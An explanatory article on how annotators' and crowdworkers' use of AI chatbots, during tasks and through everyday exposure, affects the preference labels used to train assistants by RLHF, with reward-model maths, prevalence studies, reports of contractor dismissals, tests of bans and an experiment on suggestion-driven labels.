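# AI use among preference annotators and crowdworkers, and its effect on the labels they produce

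## What is a preference label, and how can AI use reach it?

A preference label records a person's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many of these labels from annotators, who are paid to judge or label data. The companies then use the labels to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. Annotators can use AI assistants both during the task and outside work, so one model's output may influence the judgements used to train the next model.

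### From two responses to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents two answers to a prompt asking how to sleep better. The first, typical of an early language model, is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The second is structured, with a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points on daily habits, a one-line rule to remember and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Both give sensible advice, and reasonable people could prefer either.

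An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one. Developers ask for a comparison because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, comparing two answers is often easier and more reliable than giving one answer an absolute score. Some labelling screens offer a scale with "much better" at each end, and some have a box for comments. Training often uses only which answer the annotator preferred.

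The label then goes into the training of a reward model. This is usually a language model that engineers have altered to output one number, a score, in place of text. To connect scores with human choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one response:

P(structured answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

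Here d is the structured answer's score minus the short answer's score, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are 1.4 and 1.0, then d is 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and the predicted probability that the structured answer wins is 1/1.67, or about 0.60. Scores of 7.4 and 7.0 would give the same probability because only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

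Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each label, the training program computes a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 0.4, the penalty is about 0.51 for a label favoring the structured answer and about 0.91 for one favoring the short answer. The program adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. If 60 of 100 annotators chose the structured answer, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The scores therefore summarize how often people chose one kind of answer over another. Because the reward model is trained on many pairs, it can learn to give higher scores to features that annotators tended to choose, such as headings or cautious closing lines, even on prompts no annotator saw.

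In the last step, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its starting point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard version of this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Some developers now use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but still requires preference labels.

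### Who makes the labels

Some annotators are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are contractors who work on a longer project, often through a vendor. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. They gave the contractors detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly these annotators and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

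Hired experts are a more recent kind of annotator. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models, and the advertised rate for a civil rights attorney is $400 an hour. But the better-paid workforce is mixed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals dealing with layoffs, underemployed writers, people adding a side job to a full-time one, and graduates with advanced degrees facing a bad job market.

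Labs usually get preference labels from workers through a vendor. Lambert, describing the arrangement from the buyer's side, says the lab and vendor sign a contract and agree on instructions, which can be long documents full of corner cases. The vendor organises the workforce and delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The lab expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, as the early batches serve partly for calibration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's training and testing, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers do for the company through data work platforms, as quoted by ConductAtlas.

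凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature in Chinese whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the work from the worker's side. A writer who goes by Katya had lost her content-marketing work to automation. She passed an interview with an AI recruiter at Mercor, signed a contract and agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. Managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training. Her first project stopped after two days. Her second was to judge conversations between a chatbot and real users on points such as tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The briefing came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week.

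The lab ends up with very little information about the person who chose the label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists what researchers can typically observe in preference datasets: the prompt, the responses, the label, often a time stamp, and sometimes an identifier for the annotator. The datasets usually don't record what the annotator had seen or done beforehand.

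### Three routes from AI to the label

An annotator might choose the short answer about sleep if they had no AI tool open and had never used one. AI can change the resulting label to favor the structured answer in three ways.

An annotator may delegate the judgement by pasting the prompt and both answers into a chatbot, asking which is better, and clicking whichever it names. If the task requires a written rationale, she pastes that in from the chatbot as well. She can also choose an answer herself and have the chatbot write only the reasons. The label is then her own judgement, but anyone who checks her work by reading the rationale is checking text the chatbot wrote.

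An annotator may take advice from AI. Suppose she reads both answers and leans towards the short one, but a chatbot, or a suggestion built into the labelling screen, recommends the structured one because it has a line telling people with lasting problems to seek help. If she had missed that line and now thinks it important, the advice has improved her judgement by her own standards. But she may instead give way because the suggestion was worded confidently. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts an AI's suggestion that is wrong and would have judged better unaided. This is simple to establish if one of the answers contains a false statement, but much harder when the answers differ in style, because no answer key exists.

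Or she may work unaided, but with her taste or skill already changed by exposure, meaning her accumulated past contact with AI output. After a year of asking chatbots for everyday advice, she may expect a careful answer to have headings and bullet points, and pick the response that has them within seconds. Heavy use could equally make her tired of that format, or quick to spot padding in it. Exposure could also change her skill, for instance if she gets used to asking a chatbot to check facts and becomes worse at checking them alone. The exposure effect is the difference between the choices she makes and those she would have made without this history. Nobody can observe the choices she would have made, and people who use AI heavily may differ from people who do not in age, occupation and many other ways.

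Delegation and advice are both in-task use, meaning the annotator uses an AI tool while labelling, whether or not the rules allow it. Exposure requires no tool during the task and breaks no rule. A vendor could in principle detect or prevent in-task use, but it cannot undo an annotator's earlier exposure. The dataset may still contain the same entry in every case, with the structured answer marked as the winner.

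In-task use also differs from the open use of AI judges, where a lab can record the judgements as AI-generated. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of a strong model's judgement at less than a cent. When an annotator secretly delegates the judgement to a model, the lab pays the human price and records the label as human.

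### One stable preference, read with noise

Reward-model training assumes that for any pair of answers there is a fixed probability that one beats the other, and that individual labels scatter around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a stable target. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the assumption to contests between players, where chance affects each game but a player's ability stays fixed. In RLHF, the quality of an answer as annotators judge it replaces ability, and their slips, moods and indecision replace luck. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats labels as samples from the preferences of a population.

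On this view, disagreement among annotators is not a serious problem. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model could still learn from them. Careless work also does limited damage, provided it is random. If a fifth of the annotators in the sleep example click without reading, the structured answer's share falls from 60% to 58% and the fitted score gap from about 0.41 to 0.32, so the same answer still wins by a smaller margin. But when an influence pushes many annotators in the same direction, collecting more labels only measures the push more precisely. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes this distinction between random noise, which aggregation can deal with, and preferences that framing and context have systematically shaped.

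In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) split the assumption that labels reflect preferences into three parts: the annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and combining many annotators' labels recovers the true signal. They consider the assumption a reasonable approximation when one response is clearly better, but a weaker one when the comparison depends on values or vague criteria. AI use can undermine different parts of the assumption, depending on how it affects the label.

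When annotators delegate the choice to a chatbot, the label no longer reflects their own preferences. An annotator may have a firm and lasting preference for short answers, but it has no effect on the label. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Delegation therefore adds AI preference data to a dataset that the lab believes is human. It can even make the dataset look better, because twenty annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, even though their labels represent something closer to one opinion than twenty.

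When an annotator takes advice from an AI tool, her label still depends on her own view, but it also depends on what the tool suggested and whether she saw the suggestion before or after forming that view. If she first preferred the shorter of two answers and switched because the tool recommended the longer one, she would probably have kept her first choice had the tool recommended the shorter one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it a strong assumption that the interface either does not matter or draws out stable preferences. A recommendation displayed beside the answers is part of the interface. It may make the label more accurate on a point of fact while moving it further from what the annotator likes.

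With exposure the measurement can be perfectly sound. The annotator does prefer the structured answer, and the label records this correctly. She might well choose the same way next week and under a differently worded question, which are among the signs by which Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a genuine preference. What fails is the idea of a single fixed preference behind all the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose concern is annotators under stress, let the score depend on the annotator's state, s:

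P(structured answer preferred, given s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(s)))

The variable s can also stand for a history of AI use. Suppose the gap d(s) is 0.8 for heavy users and zero for light users. Heavy users then choose the structured answer 69% of the time and light users 50%. In an equal mixture the share is again about 60%, and the reward model fits a gap of roughly 0.4, which describes neither group. These numbers are invented, and the size of any real bias would depend on how many annotators share a lean and how strong it is.

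Annotation itself may add to exposure, since a contractor on a preference project reads AI output all day. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether repeated labelling shifts a person's preferences.

Whether a taste formed by AI use counts as an error depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, a lab might accept a label delegated to a chatbot, provided the chatbot applied the guidelines faithfully, but it would want to correct a taste that departed from them. If annotators provide evidence about facts, AI use matters through its effect on their accuracy. If they have authority as representatives of the public, a delegated label is worthless because it doesn't come from the person whose preference was supposed to count. Annotators whose tastes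 were shaped by AI would still have that authority, since a representative sample of the public includes heavy users of AI, and their preferences count as much as anyone's.

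## How many crowdworkers and annotators use language models, and do bans work?

Published estimates of AI use by crowdworkers during tasks range from 1% to 84%. Almost all come from surveys and writing tasks, and none is specific to preference annotators. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. A worker who consults ChatGPT in one study out of a hundred counts toward the share of workers who have ever used AI for paid work, but adds very little to the share of submitted work that involved it.

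### A third of summaries in 2023

An early estimate comes from the start of June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to condense a *New England Journal of Medicine* abstract to about 100 words. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Forty-four workers produced 46 distinct summaries.

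The researchers trained a text classifier to estimate the probability that a summary came from ChatGPT. For examples of human writing, they used the original abstracts and 128 summaries that crowdworkers had written for a study published in 2019. They also gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and used the 320 summaries it produced as examples of machine writing. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen in training. GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

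The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as written with a language model when they used a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) when they used 98%. The headline range of 33–46% therefore reflects the choice of threshold. The sampling error is larger, since the confidence intervals around the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

To check the classifier, the researchers used a script on the task page that logged each key press and paste. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. This suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for synthetic text, though five is a small sample. The other 41 summaries involved pasting, but many workers had pasted pieces of the abstract and rearranged them, so pasting alone proves little about chatbot use. The researchers therefore measured the longest passage that each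 summary shared with its abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries had very little in common with the abstract, so their pasted text probably came from a chatbot, and the classifier had marked ten of them as synthetic.

On 3 July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to workers on Prolific without mentioning AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The version published in 2025 reports a sample of 161 workers. The estimated share of synthetic summaries was 33.3% when counting those the classifier scored above 50%, 35.2% when averaging its calibrated probabilities, and 35.4% when correcting the count for the classifier's known error rates. The paste records again agreed with the classifier, which marked 55% of summaries with pasting as synthetic and 9% of those without.

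Both studies used a task on which a chatbot saves a lot of work, so they are good evidence of what crowdworkers did in 2023 when strongly tempted to use one, but not of what they did on the average task.

### Asking workers, and reading their chat histories

Surveys of workers cover more kinds of task but depend on the workers' honesty and memory. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of their participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The participants were around 800 people on Prolific, according to Stanford's business school. The researchers promised them that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for later studies.

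Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, got a much lower figure from the same platform on 28 July 2026. They asked 504 workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 workers took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each worker reported only how many statements on a list were true, and some workers' lists included an extra statement about AI use. The difference in average counts between the two groups gave an estimate of 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answers.

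The same researchers then looked at behaviour, using ChatGPT histories and Prolific records donated by 408 workers who all used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers found 12,564 submissions during which the worker had messaged ChatGPT. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied content for an answer, and it identified 7,100 such submissions, or 1.0% of the total. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand, and the model's labels matched on 88.

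Yet 68% of the 408 workers had at least one assisted submission, which makes the self-reports look far too low. In a follow-up survey, about 63% of Prolific workers said they used ChatGPT weekly. If the 408 are typical of those weekly users, at least 43% of all workers have had its help at some point, three times as many as say so. The 68% is fragile, though, because the 408 averaged almost 1,750 submissions each, and one misjudged exchange is enough to count a worker as having used AI. The 1% figure is less sensitive to such errors, since workers sent ChatGPT any message during only 1.8% of submissions. Its main weakness is that the researchers saw only ChatGPT use, and three-quarters of the 408 used another chatbot more than once a month.

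Twenty-one workers, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Because use is so concentrated, the average rate is a poor guide to how much of any one preference dataset was produced with assistance. If 5% of available annotators are heavy in-task users and a lab hires 40 annotators at random, roughly the number that Ouyang and colleagues employed, the lab has about a 13% chance of hiring no heavy users and a 14% chance of hiring four or more.

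Sehgal and colleagues also found that an increase of one standard deviation in a worker's daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds of AI assistance on a given submission. In the 2023 summary experiments, workers who said they used ChatGPT often were also more likely to use it for the task. So if heavy and light AI users label differently, the reason could be either their general exposure to AI or their use of it during the task.

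### Platforms differ more than years

Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the surveys, but workers on Mechanical Turk used generative AI much more often than those on the other two platforms.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a similar gap in behaviour. In July and August 2025 they ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms, with the same entry requirements. Using records of copying and pasting and participants' own admissions, they flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for AI use. The Mechanical Turk figure is not a reliable estimate of how many workers there use language models. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk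 participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which may point to coordinated accounts, and some who ticked the box for AI use may have been clicking at random.

Other recent figures for Prolific are close to Xu and Malkin's. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) compared keystrokes with final answers for 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers that pointed to AI or some other outside help, despite measures to deter it.

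According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 study of 13 survey companies flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve of them, and around 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) also questions the evidence that AI contamination of surveys is substantial. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but both helped write the 2023 study that found AI in a third of Prolific summaries, so a wish to protect the company does little to explain their view.

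| Study | Date of data | Platform and task | Sample | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 46 summaries | Text classifier, checked against keystrokes | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 3 July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 161 workers | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Published 2025 | Prolific, open-ended survey answers | About 800 workers | Self-report | 34% of workers |
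| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific, three studies | 928 workers | Keystrokes | About 9% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey | 50 workers | Pasting and self-report | 8% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey | 49 workers | Pasting and self-report | 83.7% of workers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | July 2026 | Prolific, any study ever | 2,500 workers | Self-report, direct and by list | 11–14% of workers |
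| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all studies | 712,930 submissions | ChatGPT histories | 1.0% of submissions |

### Is use going up?

Only a few of these estimates use similar enough methods to be compared over time. The estimates for Prolific fall from a third of the work to a hundredth between the earliest and the latest, but the tasks and methods differ too much to show that AI use declined. The common claim that use is rising has the same problem.

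The closest pair of estimates comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who repeated their Prolific study on 23 July 2023 as part of a larger experiment. Among workers who again got no instruction about AI, the estimated rate of language model use was 27.6%, compared with 35.2% by the same way of counting 20 days earlier. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference should not be read as a trend, but it shows how far an estimate can move when platform, task and method stay the same.

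In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used GPT-3.5 to detect AI-generated answers to open-ended questions in seven surveys from 2021 to 2024. It flagged an average of 6% of answers in the four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 31% in the three later ones, so use evidently rose after ChatGPT came out. Among the later surveys, it flagged 49% of answers in July 2023 (Mechanical Turk), 18% in March 2024 (Prolific) and 25% in June 2024 (Mechanical Turk). Because these three surveys also covered different topics, the differences between them are weak evidence of a trend over time.

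The remaining evidence is the repeated survey by Christoforou and colleagues, which found no change, and the chat histories studied by Sehgal and colleagues, who applied the same measure to more than three years of submissions and found no detectable increase. The chat histories are the best evidence on the question, but the researchers included a submission only if the worker's ChatGPT history covered it, so the data for early 2023 come only from early adopters. If early adopters rely on AI more than people who came to it later, the study could have missed a real rise among workers in general. It could also have missed a shift from ChatGPT to other chatbots. There is currently no good evidence that use is increasing in ordinary studies on Prolific.

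### Why a text detector cannot count clicks

Even for written answers, estimates of AI use depend heavily on the detector. When Zhang, Katoh and Pei used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as detectors, the models flagged over 40% of the answers from 2021, almost certainly all of them wrongly. The researchers also generated chatbot answers to each survey in advance and searched for close matches. With a strict threshold, this method flagged about 0.2% of answers from 2021 and 2% of those from 2023 and 2024. Depending on the method, the estimated share of the same later answers written by AI was 2%, 31% or more than half.

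A researcher can correct for errors if the detector's error rates are known:

true share = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here r is the share of answers that the detector flags, f is the share of human answers it flags by mistake, and s is the share of AI answers it catches. With r at 31% and f at 6%, as in the GPT-3.5 results, the true share of AI answers is about 26% if the detector catches all of them and about 45% if it catches 60%. Old surveys give an idea of f, although it ranged from 1% to 14% among the four from 2021. Estimating s is harder because it requires answers from real workers that are known to be AI-assisted. Many answers are also partly human and partly machine. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the detection research and concluded that nobody can yet reliably separate human from AI-assisted answers in crowdsourced free text.

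A preference label gives a detector even less evidence, because it records only a choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot would choose the structured one of the two answers about sleep 80% of the time, that an unaided annotator would choose it 60% of the time, and that one label in ten comes from a chatbot. If a label favours the structured answer, the probability that it came from a chatbot rises from 10% to about 13%. Over several hundred labels, a lab might notice that an annotator agrees unusually often with a particular chatbot. But she might be delegating, she might judge well, or she might have developed similar tastes through exposure. If a project also asks for a written rationale, a detector can test only the wording of that rationale.

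The rates don't carry over to preference comparisons either, because a summary takes several minutes to write and a click takes a second, so a chatbot saves less effort on a quick comparison. It could save more on a comparison between two long technical answers. Pay and duration may also matter, because Sehgal and colleagues found assistance more often in longer and better-paid submissions, and preference projects can be both. Their data do show that crowdworkers ask chatbots for more than prose. Among the assisted submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, and 55% involved subjective or personal answers such as attitudes, preferences and evaluations.

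Platforms have mostly checked for AI use in written answers. Prolific's test for AI-generated answers covers free-text questions, according to its chief executive, Phelim Bradley. In February 2026 the company added checks across all questions, but these look for non-human behaviour rather than for a person taking a chatbot's advice.

### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

The public evidence on people who rate chatbot responses as a job comes from journalism. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 22 September 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor described seeing people use AI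 and get fired for it all the time. Another, who had found no joy in the job and wanted "a little boost", admitted to using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, the platform that hired Katya. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert confirmed to have used AI for a task. In an internal document that Cox obtained, Mercor tells the people who review contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers are instead to judge the overall pattern, looking for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast work.

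These accounts show that some annotators on major projects use AI against the rules, but they don't establish how many. Even a full list of dismissals wouldn't. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 contractors dismisses 100 of them for AI use. If its reviewers catch every user and never make a mistake, 1% of contractors use AI. If they catch only one user in twenty, still with no false accusations, 20% do. If they wrongly accuse 1% of honest contractors, there could be 100 dismissals with no AI use. Cox's sources spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands, which fits any of these cases. The reported signs of AI use also come largely from writing, so reviewers are more likely to catch contractors who paste in a chatbot's critique than those who copy only its choice of response.

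A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes picked responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one, so odd labels can have causes other than AI use.

### What bans and obstacles achieve

The best test of a ban is an experiment that Veselovsky and colleagues ran on Prolific on 23 July 2023. They gave 720 workers the summary task and randomly divided them into nine groups. Workers got either no request about AI, an indirect request to use their own words, or a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. Within each of these conditions, workers either faced no obstacle, saw the abstract as an image, or had copy-paste disabled. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

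| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut estimated use by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect. The figures for individual groups are noisy because each group had about 80 people. A model fitted to all nine groups is more reliable, and it shows that the direct request and each obstacle significantly reduced use. Some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms, in which case the true percentage reduction was larger.

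Without obstacles, 15.8% of workers who received no request admitted to using ChatGPT, compared with 3.0% of those directly asked not to use it. The classifier's estimate fell much less, from 27.6% to 24.0%, so the ban seems to have done more to stop people admitting to AI use than to stop them using it. The researchers warn of this effect, and add that disabling copy-paste removes one of the main signs of AI use. The direct request also reduced the quality of the summaries. Workers who received it kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms, and the result was similar among summaries that the classifier considered human.

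Xu and Malkin tried similar measures in 2025. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to agree to complete the drone survey without AI. They flagged none of these participants, but flagged four of another 50 who got no such request. The groups were too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy-paste, and 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. The researchers estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 83.7%, because their original method relied mostly on pasting.

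Breaking a ban on AI use also seems to carry little penalty on Prolific. In the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision came from studies whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. The researchers running those studies approved all 60, presumably without knowing that AI had been used. Overall, approval rates were almost the same for assisted and unassisted work, at 99.6% and 99.7%.

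Vendors such as Mercor can threaten harsher penalties than a lost payment, and their contractors have more to lose. We don't know whether this reduces AI use more than politely asking workers on Prolific not to use it. The obstacles may also work less well for preference labels than for summaries, because a worker who only has to click pastes no text into the task. None of these measures affects exposure.

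### When researchers would allow it

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed AI use in their data. Even very low use among workers could produce this share of researchers. If 1% of submissions involve AI, a researcher who collects 200 has an 87% chance of receiving at least one. The share was higher, at 60%, among researchers with more than five years' experience. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey. Nine of the 155 respondents used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not forbid it.

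Nearly all of the 44 researchers who found suspect answers had expected AI use, and 31 of them had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. Researchers whose precautions worked would not be among the 44, so these figures don't show that precautions are useless. Of the ten who had expected AI use and done nothing, half were unsure what to do. Of the 44, 57% excluded the suspect answers, and 14% kept at least some without special treatment.

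From the answers, Velutharambath and colleagues draw three positions on permitted use:

- Restricted use suits studies of attitudes, behaviour or personal experience, and any study in which differences between people matter. Of 120 researchers who gave a view, 14 thought AI use was never acceptable in crowdsourcing. Some of them asked why anyone would pay a crowd if a model's output would do.
- Controlled use suits factual tasks, or help with grammar and phrasing. About half of the 120 accepted AI in some situations of this kind. The instructions should give examples of what workers may and may not do, and workers should disclose which tool they used and how.
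- Unrestricted use suits studies of how people work with AI. A third of the 120 named cases like this.

Labs would usually have reason to restrict AI use in preference labelling, because they are paying to learn what people prefer. They have less reason to restrict it when annotators check facts or only apply a lab's guidelines. For those tasks, a lab could reasonably allow chatbots and require annotators to say when they use them. Disclosure depends on honesty as much as a ban does, but annotators who are allowed to use AI have less reason to hide it, and the lab would learn which labels were made with AI help.

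## What happens to labels when an annotator uses AI during the task?

Annotators who see an AI's suggestion tend to adopt it, and their labels then agree more with the AI and with one another. The best evidence comes from two large experiments, one on tagging interview excerpts and one on checking facts. Both recruited Prolific workers, and the groups differed mainly in what they saw on the screen. The groups had probably had similar past exposure to AI, so the differences between their labels come from AI use during the task. When an annotator lets a chatbot make the whole choice, the label will reflect any bias in the chatbot's judgement.

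### Tagging with a model's suggestions

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read excerpts from recorded conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and tagged each excerpt by theme. They chose from 20 tags, such as "Family & Friends" or "Basing decisions on data", and could apply several or none. Workers in a trial run often disagreed about which tags applied, so the task leaves room for judgement, as preference labelling does.

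Five workers tagged each of 200 excerpts. A control group worked unaided, while three other groups saw the tags that GPT-4 had chosen for the excerpt. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a heading that said the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the answer form. Workers in all three groups could ignore the suggestions. The researchers counted a tag as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five workers applied it.

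The unaided crowd applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen. The crowds that saw GPT-4's tags applied between 81% and 87% of them across three ways of presenting the tags, so telling workers that the tags came from an AI did little to discourage their use. When the suggestions came from Meta's Llama 3.1 instead, the overlap was 65%.

Workers with GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79 seconds on an excerpt, compared with about 54 seconds for unaided workers, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question that asked them to rate the suggestions. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community's concerns better. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on check questions that almost everyone in the trial run had answered the same way. Overall, about 12% of workers' answers to these questions were wrong.

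### A better score for an unchanged model

Researchers often use labels from people as an answer key for testing a model. A common measure of how well the model's labels match the key is the F1 score. For a single tag it is:

F1 = 2 × (excerpts both tagged) / (excerpts the model tagged + excerpts the crowd tagged)

The score is 1 if the model and the crowd put the tag on exactly the same excerpts and 0 if they have none in common. It is lower when the model adds tags that the crowd didn't give or misses tags that the crowd did give.

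The tag "Basing decisions on data" shows how suggestions can raise GPT-4's F1 score when the crowd's labels are the answer key. The unaided crowd put the tag on four excerpts, and the crowd that saw GPT-4's tags in a plain list put it on 19. Suppose GPT-4 put it on 20 excerpts, including all four that the unaided crowd chose and 16 of the other crowd's 19. Its score is then 2 × 4 / (20 + 4), or 0.33, against the unaided crowd's labels and 2 × 16 / (20 + 19), or 0.82, against the other crowd's, even though GPT-4's tags are the same in both calculations. The figures for GPT-4's tags and the overlaps are invented, but Schroeder and colleagues report similar scores for this tag, 0.36 and 0.81.

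Averaged over all 20 tags, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 when measured against the unaided crowd's labels to 0.79 against the assisted crowd's. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A lab that tested its model against labels made with that model's help would therefore get an inflated score, even if five people had reviewed every item. The suggestions also changed how common some motives appeared to be in the conversations. Basing decisions on data was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels but tied for second most common in the assisted ones.

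The shift may have been partly an improvement, because people choosing from 20 tags will overlook some and a suggestion can remind them. It may also have been partly anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. The experiment measured how far workers moved towards the model's suggestions, but it had no independent answer key to show how often those changes were correct.

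### Why a shared suggestion raises agreement

Suggestions also made the workers agree more with one another. All five unaided workers applied the same suggested tag in 8% of cases, compared with 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

Agreement can rise without anyone judging better. In the example of the two answers about sleep, 60% of unaided annotators prefer the structured one. The chance that two randomly picked annotators agree, by both choosing the structured answer or both choosing the short one, is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If a chatbot recommends the structured answer to everyone, half of the annotators follow it, and the rest choose as before, the share choosing the structured answer rises to 80%. The chance that two annotators agree then rises to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and the chance that five all agree rises from about 9% to 33%.

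If the chatbot had recommended the short answer instead, agreement between two annotators would also have risen, to 58%. Agreement rises whichever answer the chatbot recommends, so higher agreement is not evidence that the recommendation was good.

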